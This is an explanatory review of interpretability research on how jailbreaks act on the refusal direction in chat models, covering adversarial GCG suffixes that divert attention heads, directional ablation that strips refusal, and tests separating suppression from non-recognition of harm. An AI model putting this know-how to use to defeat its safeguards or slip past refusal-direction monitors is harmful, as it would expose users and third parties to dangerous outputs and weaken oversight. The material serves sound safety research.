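# Whether jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction or route around it in language models

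## What the refusal direction is, and how to tell suppression from routing around

A chat model is a language model trained to follow instructions in conversation and to decline harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to give a harmful answer, for instance by wrapping a harmful request in a story or appending a string of characters that a search program has found to work. Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which they obtain a harmful answer, but this rate doesn't show what changed inside the model.

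Since 2024, researchers have known that refusal in many open chat models (models whose weights anyone can download) depends heavily on a single direction in the internal activations, called the refusal direction. They can measure activation along this direction, which is high when the model is about to refuse and low when it is about to help. When a jailbreak succeeds, this activation might drop, possibly causing the model to comply. It might instead stay high while the model complies anyway, or never rise because the model misclassified the request as harmless. The difference matters for safeguards because a monitor that tracks the refusal direction will detect the jailbreak if activation stays high but miss it if activation is low.

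### The residual stream and the chat template

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 18 in one small model discussed below and 80 in the largest. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts read the token's vector and add their output to it:

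new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote only by adding its negative.

A token's vector can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so a reading depends on where in the prompt one takes it. A chat template surrounds the user's request with fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's turn begins. The last instruction token is the final token of the request itself. The post-instruction tokens are the template tokens between the request and the answer. Llama 3 has five: a marker that closes the user's turn, three tokens that form a header naming the assistant, and a blank line. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the residual stream at the last post-instruction token.

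The post-instruction tokens are convenient for measurement because they are identical for every request. If their activations differ between two prompts, the difference must come from the text before them.

### Finding the direction, removing it and adding it

The method that later work builds on comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. At a given layer and post-instruction position, they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts (call the result μ) and over the harmless prompts (ν), and subtracted one mean from the other:

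r = μ − ν

Subtracting the means cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common and leaves the average difference between them, a vector r whose length is the distance between the two means. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which keeps only the direction.

Each combination of layer and token position yields a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested them on 32 further harmful prompts and 32 further harmless ones. They kept the candidate whose removal weakened refusal the most, provided that adding it caused refusals on harmless prompts and removing it left behaviour on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction that close to the output may only represent the word "I", which begins many refusals. Blocking that word would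 stop refusals without revealing how the model produces them.

Two interventions then test what the direction does. Directional ablation removes the component of an activation x along r̂:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The quantity r̂ · x is the projection, the length of the activation's component along the direction. Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and every token, which leaves the model no place to rebuild the component. Activation addition goes the other way. It adds the whole difference of means at the one layer that r came from, at all token positions:

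x′ = x + r

This shifts a harmless prompt's activations by exactly the average distance between harmless and harmful prompts.

They did this in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led the models to give unsafe answers. When the direction was added instead, models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed after ablation in most of the models, so general damage does not explain the loss of refusal.

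These strong results have held up reasonably well. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that a single direction is still enough to induce and to remove safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, although several different directions work about equally well. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that using a direction to remove refusals has not become uniformly harder in newer models.

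One reservation in the original work that bears directly on jailbreaks is that removing the direction did not always eliminate refusal. Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in the HarmBench test set. With Llama 2's default system prompt, the figure was 22.6%, so something other than this one direction was also preventing harmful answers.

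The other reservation is that the direction may represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues grant this, and say they named the direction for what it does. If it does represent harm, a low reading might mean that the model does not represent the request as harmful, which is a different failure from representing it as harmful and still not refusing.

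### Three explanations and the tests that separate them

Under the suppression hypothesis, a jailbreak lowers activation along the refusal direction, and this drop causes the model to comply. Both parts need evidence, because activation might fall a little as a by-product of some other change that actually causes the compliance.

If a jailbreak routes around the refusal direction, activation along the direction is about as strong as it is on harmful prompts the model refuses, but the model still complies. Either whatever normally turns that activation into a refusal has failed, or something else has outweighed it.

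Under the third explanation, non-recognition, activation along the refusal direction stays low because the model does not represent the request as harmful. The refusal mechanism is intact and would have worked if something had triggered it.

Three tests help distinguish suppression from routing around. The first is to measure the level along the refusal direction during a successful attack and compare it with the levels on the same request without the attack and on harmless requests. The second is to restore a lost signal during a successful jailbreak and see whether refusal returns. The third requires a separate measure of harm. Researchers compute the same difference of means at the last instruction token instead of the post-instruction tokens, and the resulting harmfulness direction tracks whether the model judges the request harmful. The finding that the harmfulness and refusal signals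 can change independently is fairly well supported, and Kumar and Ahuja (2026) review it in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*.

| Explanation | Level along the refusal direction during the attack | Restoring the lost signal | Level along the harmfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Falls towards the harmless level | Refusal returns | High |
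| Routing around | Stays near the level on refused prompts | Little to restore, and topping it up changes little | High, as a rule |
| Non-recognition | Low throughout | Refusal may well appear, as it would on a harmless request | Low |

The level along the refusal direction can identify routing around, but it can't distinguish suppression from non-recognition, because both predict a low projection. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix lowered one small model's refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests. On its own, that result is consistent with the suffix blocking the signal or keeping the model from recognizing the harm.

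A restoration test, which adds the refusal direction back, often doesn't settle how a jailbreak worked. If refusal returns, that is evidence against routing around, but the jailbreak may have either suppressed the direction itself or led the model to represent a dangerous request as harmless. Adding the direction can restore refusal in both cases, since it makes a model refuse even to discuss yoga. Only a separate measurement of whether the model represents the request as harmful can distinguish the two, so studies that report the refusal direction alone support weaker conclusions than they may appear to.

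Suppression requires that the drop in projection caused the model to comply, and restoring the projection can establish this if the amount added back matches the amount lost. Suppose an attack lowers the projection from 8 to 6 and the model complies. Adding back the missing 2 units tests whether that loss mattered. Adding 8 units would only test whether a large enough push can force a refusal, which Arditi and colleagues had already shown.

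A real attack may not fit any single row of the table. It may lower the projection only partly, or one part of the attack may lower the signal while another overrides what is left. *HARC* (2026) describes a rewriting attack that turns the harm reading negative while the refusal signal rises, which none of the three explanations predicts.

### Measurement choices that can change the verdict

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and reach opposite conclusions because they took their readings differently.

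The most obvious problem is that the refusal direction is measured at different token positions. Arditi and colleagues took it from the last token of the prompt in nine of their 13 models, from the fifth token from the end in Yi 6B and both Llama 3 models, and from the second from the end in Gemma 2B. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also varies the position, using the last token in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B. These choices are reasonable because the most effective position differs between models, but they mean that "the refusal signal fell" can refer to different places in different models. The difference is even larger between prompt and answer. Under one persona attack, *HARC* reports a weak refusal signal while the model processes the prompt and a strong one once it generates the answer. A team would therefore report suppression if it measured only the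 prompt, and routing around if it measured only the answer.

The choice of layer raises the same problem. The layers that Arditi and colleagues selected ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model in Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B. A signal can also fail at one depth and survive at another. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that some attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention component) in early layers become less active under attack, while others in the middle layers stay active.

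A refusal direction read from the final token can be misleading in late layers. *COSMIC* (2025), which selects the direction automatically, found that in Llama 3.1 70B, candidates from the other four post-instruction tokens scored best between layers 25 and 35, while scores for candidates from the final token rose sharply only after those layers. *COSMIC* discards these late candidates as false positives because they are so close to the output that they can change the first word of the answer without affecting the processing that led to it.

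Measuring an attack's effect on the refusal signal also requires a control for the text it adds. A jailbreak usually makes a prompt longer, and any extra text changes activations, because it gives the attention heads more tokens to spread over and puts the request further from the end of the prompt. To control for this, Arditi and colleagues appended random suffixes of the same length as the adversarial one. Random text would be a poor match for role-play prompts, so Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, place a harmless request on the same topic inside the same role-play and measure the gap between the harmful and harmless versions. Without such a control, a fall in the refusal signal may be due to the longer prompt rather than the attack.

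#### Cosine against projection

Studies also differ in the quantity they report. Some give the projection onto the refusal direction. Others, including Arditi and colleagues in their work on suffixes, give the cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the activation's total length:

cosine = (r̂ · x) / ‖x‖

An example with invented numbers shows how far the projection and the cosine can diverge. An activation of length 10 has a projection of 8 on the refusal direction, so its cosine with that direction is 8/10, or 0.8. An attack then adds material unrelated to refusal, which increases the activation's length to 20 but leaves the projection at 8. The cosine falls to 8/20, or 0.4, even though the attack hasn't suppressed the component along the refusal direction. Only the other components have grown, from a combined length of 6 to about 18.

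It would be too quick to conclude that the cosine is simply the wrong measure. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that current models normalise the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward part reads it. The normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is its length divided by the square root of the number of entries, d. Leaving aside a fixed rescaling of each entry that follows, the refusal component that reaches the next part of the model is therefore

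√d × (r̂ · x) / ‖x‖

and that is the cosine times a constant. In the invented example the next layer really does receive the refusal signal at half strength. The attack has diluted the signal without removing any of it, and dilution could in principle be enough to produce compliance.

The choice between projection and cosine also changes how much of the refusal direction an experimenter has to add back in a restoration test. In the example, the projection has not fallen, so an experimenter who relies on it would see nothing to restore and skip the test. Returning the cosine to 0.8 would require raising the projection from 8 to about 24, because the other components have grown so much.

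Some evidence suggests that angle matters more than length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven models. Classifiers given activations scaled to equal length did nearly as well as those given the raw activations, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. The study covered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, but not refusal. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that lengths vary far more from prompt to prompt in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, which makes a drop in cosine harder to interpret in Gemma. It is sensible to report both quantities along with the activation's length, but few studies do.

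Neither number means much without a baseline. It is natural to read a projection of zero as "no refusal", and Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is a mistake. Activations do not cluster around zero, so the harmless prompts themselves may sit well above or below it. In one recurrent model, setting the component to zero produced gibberish, while setting it to the harmless average produced fluent text. Their remedy is to measure from the harmless mean:

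α = r · (x − ν) / ‖r‖²

On this scale, the average harmless prompt scores 0 and the average refused harmful prompt scores 1. If harmless prompts project at 3 and harmful ones at 8 (invented numbers again), an attack that leaves the projection at 4 has an α of 0.2. The attack has removed four fifths of the signal, although the raw projection has only halved.

### Why restoration tests are imperfect

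A restoration test can give a false positive, because any sufficiently large disturbance may stop a model from giving a harmful answer. The experimenter therefore needs a control that adds a random direction of the same size. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes one test in which adding a harm direction restored refusal on 48% of attacked prompts, while random directions of equal length restored it on 14%.

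A restoration test can also err by finding too little. The most instructive evidence of this comes from *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A restoration test assumes that if removing a signal ends refusal, adding it back should restore refusal. Liu and colleagues tested that assumption in a deliberately artificial setting. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers, A and B, once with an instruction to answer and once with an instruction to withhold the answer. Using these matched pairs, they averaged the displacement between the answering state and the refusing state over 256 cases, then added that average to a model that was about to answer.

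At layer 16, adding the refusal direction at strength 0.5 cut answers from 100% to zero, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at strength 2. The two outcomes need separate scores, because counting every missing answer as a refusal would make the test look successful at a strength that only stopped the model from answering.

The direction that Liu and colleagues added separates answering a harmless question from withholding the answer on instruction. Studies of jailbreaks use the harmful-minus-harmless direction instead, and the two may behave differently. Wang and colleagues found that refusals which a prompt orders on harmless questions are much harder to control than safety refusals, even with five directions at once. Liu and colleagues' result therefore shows that adding and removing a direction need not have equal and opposite effects, but not how large the difference is for a jailbroken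 model.

Liu and colleagues also tried a more direct method that avoids averaging, copying whole activations from one run into the other. Copying the answering run's activation into the refusing run at the final token alone made the model answer every time at the later layers. The reverse copy at layer 16 produced no refusals. Copying the last three tokens raised refusals to 84% (the same figure as before, but from a different experiment), and copying the last four brought them back to zero. Nobody has a good explanation for that drop. When they replaced the instruction to withhold the answer with one to give the wrong letter, the asymmetry between copying one way and the other disappeared, so it seems related to refusal rather than to conflicting instructions in general.

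The next test used 66 harmful prompts, which are closer to the case at hand. Copying in the refusing state restored refusal 45% of the time at layer 16, 2% at layer 22 and never at layer 26. By layer 22, compliance was largely determined, so restoring the signal there came too late. Someone who tested only that layer would conclude that restoring the signal does nothing, and might wrongly infer that the model complies by some other route.

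In the larger Qwen2.5 models (14 and 32 billion parameters), adding or removing the average displacement had no effect on behaviour at the layers Liu and colleagues tried. I would not read too much into this, because the choice of layer may account for part of the failure. In the 32-billion model, even copying whole activations had no effect at those layers and began to work only from layer 40. Size alone cannot be the obstacle, since Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a direction computed from harmful prompts.

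Kumar and Ahuja avoid the question of dose by repairing one successful jailbreak at a time with the model's own activations on the original, refused request. The two prompts differ in length, so the researchers repeat or skip tokens of the original until the lengths match. They then replace the jailbreak's activations, one token and one interpretable component at a time, until the model refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B this took six replacements on average, while earlier methods generally failed even after 20. The replacements that mattered most in early layers were at the tokens of the request, and in later layers they were almost all at punctuation and post-instruction tokens.

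This test is gentler than adding a large multiple of an average, because every repaired value is one the model produced on the bare request. But the components it repairs need not lie along the refusal direction, so a success shows only that the jailbreak changed something refusal depends on. Another measurement is needed to tell whether the jailbreak changed the refusal signal or the recognition of harm that comes before it.

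## Adversarial suffixes and the attention they divert

The evidence for suppression is strongest for adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually gibberish, that an attacker appends to a harmful request. A search program finds the string by trying changes to its tokens and keeping those that make the model more likely to open its answer with agreement. Most studies below use one such program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG optimizes only for the opening words of the answer, so any effect on the refusal direction is a by-product.

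The suffix comes after the request, and a token's vector cannot draw on later tokens, so the suffix does not change the vectors at the request's own tokens. If the model represents the harm by the last token of the request, as work on the harmfulness direction suggests, the suffix cannot erase that representation. It can only change what later tokens take from the request, especially the post-instruction tokens, where the model determines how to begin its answer.

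### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues tested a single effective jailbreak suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They chose 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses on their own and ran each one three ways: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, newly drawn each time. For comparison, they ran 128 harmless instructions that the model answers. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

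The cosine was high on the plain harmful instructions. It stayed high when a random suffix followed them but fell to roughly the level of the harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix, so the extra length of the prompt can't explain the drop.

They then asked which parts of the model were responsible, using a method called direct feature attribution. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a token's vector x at any depth is its starting vector e plus everything that the attention heads (h) and feed-forward parts (m) have written so far. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections:

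r̂ · x = r̂ · e + Σ (r̂ · h) + Σ (r̂ · m)

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the refusal signal. The method misses indirect contributions, such as a head writing something that a later layer turns into refusal.

Arditi and colleagues selected the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. These heads wrote far less along that direction with the adversarial suffix than with a random suffix or none. Dilution by unrelated components would not reduce the heads' own output along the refusal direction, although it can lower the cosine similarity with it.

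The reason lies in where the heads were attending. A head's output at the last token is a weighted sum over the tokens it can see:

head output = Σ aᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attention the head gives to token i, vᵢ is what it would copy from that token, and the attention weights add up to one. A suffix cannot change the vectors at the request's tokens, so it cannot change their vᵢ. It can only reduce the attention they receive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 0.8 of its attention to request tokens that each carry 10 units of refusal, and the rest to tokens that carry none. The head then writes 8 units of refusal. If a suffix reduces the request's share of attention to 0.1, the head writes only 1 unit, although the request tokens carry as much refusal as before.

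Arditi and colleagues found that the eight heads normally attend mostly to the request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead, much more than they did to random text.

The experiment covers one model and one suffix, and Arditi and colleagues say that it is not a comprehensive account of how suffixes work. It also measures a fall in the refusal signal without testing whether the fall causes the compliance. Lost output from a few heads may not fully explain that compliance. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that switching off up to 20 safety-related heads left nearly all refusals in place, whereas diverting the attention of such heads produced compliance. Perhaps other heads compensate for one that is switched off, while a diverted head writes something that actively favours an answer. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* also found some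 heads that stay active under attack.

### Blocking the path from the suffix

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) have since run larger experiments to test whether the diverted attention matters. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, they generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on a single request, and tried them all on 741 harmful instructions, for nearly 900,000 prompts. A suffix's universality is the share of instructions it works on. Most suffixes had a universality above 2%, and the strongest reached between 20% and 60%.

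The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped chosen groups of later tokens from attending to the suffix. The jailbreaks almost always failed when the post-instruction template tokens could not attend to it, but only occasionally when the block applied just to the answer's tokens. Blocking the path from the suffix to the template usually defeated the attack even when the researchers had written an agreeing opening into the answer, so this path does more than supply an agreeable first word.

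The reverse test used 300 pairs of jailbreak attempts, each with one failed and one successful attempt at the same request. Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the attention outputs at the post-instruction tokens from the successful attempt into the failed one, and most of the failed attempts then succeeded. The attention outputs at those few template tokens are therefore usually enough to determine whether a jailbreak works.

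To measure how far a suffix takes over, they split the attention output at the last post-instruction token by source. Call the whole output Y and the part that comes from a group of tokens Y_T. The group's dominance is

D_T = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

and the scores of all the tokens add up to one. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than one and a half times as high as the other suffixes they tested, which included random text, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In one example, the request's own contribution began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15.

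More dominant suffixes also tend to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance at layer 20 and universality was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. The pattern held when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts the model had refused, so high dominance is not simply a result of the model complying.

They also weakened the takeover directly. During each run, they scaled the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the post-instruction tokens down to a tenth of their size. On a set of prompts where GCG had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 9% in Gemma 2 2B, 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on general tests dropped by at most about two percentage points.

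This is good causal evidence that suffixes work by diverting attention, but it does not quite establish suppression. The dominance score measures how much the suffix contributes at the last token, not what it contributes. A suffix could crowd out the refusal signal, or it could leave that signal in place and outweigh it with a separate push towards compliance. Blocking the path would defeat the attack in either case. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the link to the refusal direction open.

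The shift of attention also occurs in larger models. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured it in four models with seven to nine billion parameters while GCG optimised suffixes for 100 harmful requests. They divided the attention the request receives with the suffix by the attention it receives alone. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. An unoptimised suffix also takes up some attention, which the starting value controls for, but most of the loss came during optimisation.

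Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) report an exception in *Beyond Suffixes*, where they used GCG to optimise tokens placed before the request instead of after it. On Llama-2-7B, these prefixes succeeded on 35% of requests, compared with 40% for suffixes, yet in successful attacks the attention at most layers stayed on the request. However, they measured attention from the answer tokens, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the post-instruction tokens matter most. A prefix can also alter the vectors of the request itself, which a suffix cannot do because it comes later. A head might therefore attend to the request as usual but pick up less that triggers refusal. Diverted attention may thus explain how suffixes work, but not how all optimised strings do.

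### Does anything besides the refusal direction predict success?

If adversarial suffixes work by suppressing the refusal signal, those that lower it most should succeed most often, and other changes to the activations should matter little. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each model, they used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, giving 990,000 question-suffix pairs per model.

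They took three measurements at the layer that supplies the refusal direction. The first is how strongly the bare question activates refusal, r · x. The other two describe the change that the suffix makes, from x to x′:

push = r · x − r · x′

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (x′ − x) at right angles to r

The push is how far the suffix lowers the activation along the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation in all other directions combined. The push is a difference between dot products rather than cosines, so growth of the activation in other directions cannot inflate it.

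Plots of the cosine with the refusal direction across layers largely reproduced the result of Arditi and colleagues in all four models. The three most successful suffixes in each model reduced the cosine substantially, while the three least successful barely reduced it. Unsuccessful suffixes are a stricter comparison than random text because they came from the same search as the successful ones.

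They then fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds that a suffix succeeds change with each measurement. The regressions account for some questions being easier to jailbreak than others and some suffixes being stronger in general. The table gives the coefficients for each measurement alone and for all three together. A positive coefficient means that higher values of the measurement go with higher odds of success. All the coefficients shown are statistically significant.

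| Model | Push, alone | Push, together | Orthogonal shift, alone | Orthogonal shift, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.59 | 3.05 | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.87 | 3.45 | 0.08 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.56 | 3.61 | 2.54 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. In Qwen2.5-3B, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21 when the other measurements are at their averages, while increasing the orthogonal shift by one standard deviation multiplies them by about 1.3.

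On its own, the orthogonal shift predicts success, and the effect looks substantial in three of the models. Most of that effect disappears once the regression includes the push. The orthogonal shift was largely a proxy for the push, because a suffix that disturbs the activations a lot tends to move them in every direction at once. The remaining effect is small, and it helps the attack in two models and hinders it in the other two. Even where it helps, it doesn't necessarily indicate a second mechanism, because movement in other directions can lengthen the activation and so dilute the refusal signal that the next layer receives.

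Taken alone, the starting level of refusal predicts jailbreak success only in Vicuna, where questions that activate refusal strongly are harder to jailbreak. With the push held fixed, a higher starting level clearly lowers the odds of success in Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2 (coefficients of −1.29, −4.85 and −1.38), but has no detectable effect in Llama 3.2. The activation that remains under the attack is the starting level minus the push. If that remainder determines whether the model refuses, a higher starting level should hurt the attack and a larger push should help it, as they do in Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2.

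The regressions strongly support suppression, but they have two weaknesses. In Llama 3.2, the three measurements and their interactions explain only 19% of the variation in success, compared with 50% to 69% in the other models, so most of what makes a suffix work there is unexplained. The orthogonal shift is also a crude measure because it combines movement in every other direction into one length. A suffix that moved the activation a short way along a particular direction that promotes compliance would score low on it. The regressions are therefore evidence against the idea that suffixes work by disturbing the model in general, but they can't rule out a specific second route.

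Regressions also cannot show that the push causes the success. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tried to test this more directly by changing the search so that it also favoured suffixes with a larger push. In Llama 3.2, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 pairs at the best setting, but fell below the original number when the search weighted the push too heavily. A similar change favouring the orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000, too few to conclude much from. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) optimised suffixes for Llama-2-7B solely to lower the signal along the refusal direction. The share of answers without refusal phrases rose from 39% with no suffix to as much as 91%, but at most 9% of the answers were harmful, compared with more than half under directional ablation. Either those suffixes lowered the signal less thoroughly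 than ablation does, or a successful suffix must also do something else, such as leave the model able to give a sensible answer.

### Why Vicuna still seemed to recognise the harm

An earlier study, *Representation Engineering* (2023), appears to contradict all this. It tested whether Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on Llama, represents a harmful request as safe when jailbroken. A harm direction derived from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. The accuracy stayed above 90% under an adversarial suffix that cut the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 99% to 16%. The study concluded that the model still represented the harm and that something else must explain its compliance. Arditi and colleagues noted the conflict with their own result.

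The difference between the models is unlikely to explain the conflict. The suffix-transfer study included Vicuna-13B among its four models, and a larger push away from refusal was as strongly associated with success in Vicuna as in Qwen. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) followed up the Vicuna result with many kinds of jailbreak and also found that effective ones mostly lowered the model's harm signal. The position of the reading doesn't explain the conflict either, because both studies took readings at the end of the prompt.

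Arditi and colleagues report the level of a signal, while *Representation Engineering* reports how well a signal separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. A signal can fall a long way and still separate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful instructions normally score 8 and harmless ones 3, and that a suffix lowers both by 5. Harmful instructions now score 3, the level at which the model normally answers, and harmless ones score −2. A classifier could still separate the two groups perfectly, but only if the harmless instructions also carry the suffix and the classifier's threshold moves down. With the old threshold, halfway between 3 and 8, every attacked request would count as harmless.

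The directions also differ, and this explanation does not depend on the threshold. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction for its effect on refusal, by testing what happened when they removed or added it. *Representation Engineering* took the first principal component, the direction along which the differences between paired harmful and harmless instructions vary most. Its harmful examples came from a set of requests written to test safety, and its harmless ones from people's ordinary conversations with chatbots, so the two sets differ in subject and style as well as in harm. A suffix doesn't change the subject of a request, so a direction that partly tracks subject could still sort instructions correctly after the refusal signal had collapsed.

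Both results can therefore hold, and together they fit suppression better than either does alone. Under suppression, the refusal signal falls while information about the harm survives. *Representation Engineering* also tried to make use of the surviving information with an intervention that depends on which way the harm reading already points:

x′ = x + sign(v · x) v

Here v is the harm direction. The rule pushes each activation further towards harmful or harmless, whichever way it already leans. With the suffix present, this raised refusals of harmful instructions from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions that the model followed fell only from 98% to 92%.

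In most cases, the reading must still have pointed towards harm, though perhaps more weakly, because the rule would have strengthened a reversed reading and refusal should not have returned. The result is also evidence against routing around, since a stronger harm signal was enough to restore refusal. But adding the harm direction to every activation worked almost as well, restoring refusal to 81%, and neither intervention was scaled to match what the suffix had removed, so the size of the addition alone may have caused some of these refusals. Measuring harm and refusal separately on the same attacked prompts would show more directly which of the two signals an attack lowers.

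## Persona, rewriting and code attacks measured on two directions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both directions on the same prompts. They started from the observation that models refused significantly fewer harmful instructions when the post-instruction tokens, the part of the chat template that follows the request, were removed. The request itself was still complete, so part of what produces a refusal must normally happen at those tokens.

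### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

When a model behaves as intended, harm and refusal always go together, so only its mistakes can show which of the two an activation reflects. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected plain instructions, with no jailbreak attached, on which models went wrong: harmful ones they answered and harmless ones they refused. For comparison, they averaged the activations over harmful instructions the model refused (call this centre c₁) and over harmless ones it answered (c₂). An activation x then gets a score for the centre it resembles more:

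s = cos(x, c₁) − cos(x, c₂)

Both cosines divide by the length of x, so the score works much like a cosine with a difference of means. It is zero when x is equally similar to both centres. Adding a component at right angles to both centres lengthens x, which shrinks the score towards zero but can't change its sign.

At the last instruction token, the model's mistakes grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Hidden states for harmful instructions that the model answered were closer to those for harmful instructions it refused, and hidden states for harmless instructions that it refused were closer to those for harmless instructions it answered. At the last post-instruction token, the same mistakes grouped by whether the model refused or answered. Of the positions tested, which included neighbouring tokens, only the last instruction token showed grouping by harmfulness for both kinds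 of mistake in every model.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another interpretation of the template-token result. Clustering can't rule out that activations at the template tokens still represent harm, and that the model misclassified the requests it handled wrongly.

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, or an angle of roughly 84 degrees. The directions differ, but adding either one makes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless instructions. The angle doesn't show what each direction does, so separating their roles requires a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different answers.

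### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues built such a task by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it couldn't. This reverses the usual pattern, in which "Certainly" normally opens a helpful answer to a harmless request and "No" goes with refusing a harmful one.

The model answers "No" when asked about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it unchanged. The model answers "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, and Zhao and colleagues could change this to "No" by either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction.

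The bomb example is more informative than the cake example, because an unchanged answer about cake might only mean that the researchers added too little of the refusal direction to matter. In the bomb example, adding the direction clearly has an effect, and the model gives the answer that denies any harm. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

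One reader objected that "refusal" has changed its meaning here. In the steering experiments it means declining to help, but in this task it means answering "No", which is an answer to the question rather than a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, and that it seems to produce whatever words express refusal in the context. Without the two prescribed answers, they expected the model to decline some questions and reply to others with something like "No".

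The two directions are still distinct despite this objection, since only one of them changes the model's judgment of harm in the expected way. But the objection weakens the idea that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline. A low value along that direction during a jailbreak might mean little more than that the model isn't about to open with a negative phrase.

### Refusal falls under every type of jailbreak, harmfulness under only some

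Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts at both positions, covering adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. Refusal scores were negative overall, as they are for harmless instructions that the model answers. Dilution by unrelated material alone can't explain this, because it would only pull a positive score towards zero. Some of the jailbreaks still had large harmfulness scores.

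For those jailbreaks, the result fits suppression, and it seems unlikely that the model failed to recognize the harm. For the others, the model may have missed it. In their July 2025 abstract, Zhao and colleagues wrote that certain jailbreaks reduce refusal signals without "reversing" the model's belief about harm. In the conference abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they strengthened the claim by replacing "reversing" with "suppressing". The earlier wording is safer because a harmfulness score can drop a long way and still be positive.

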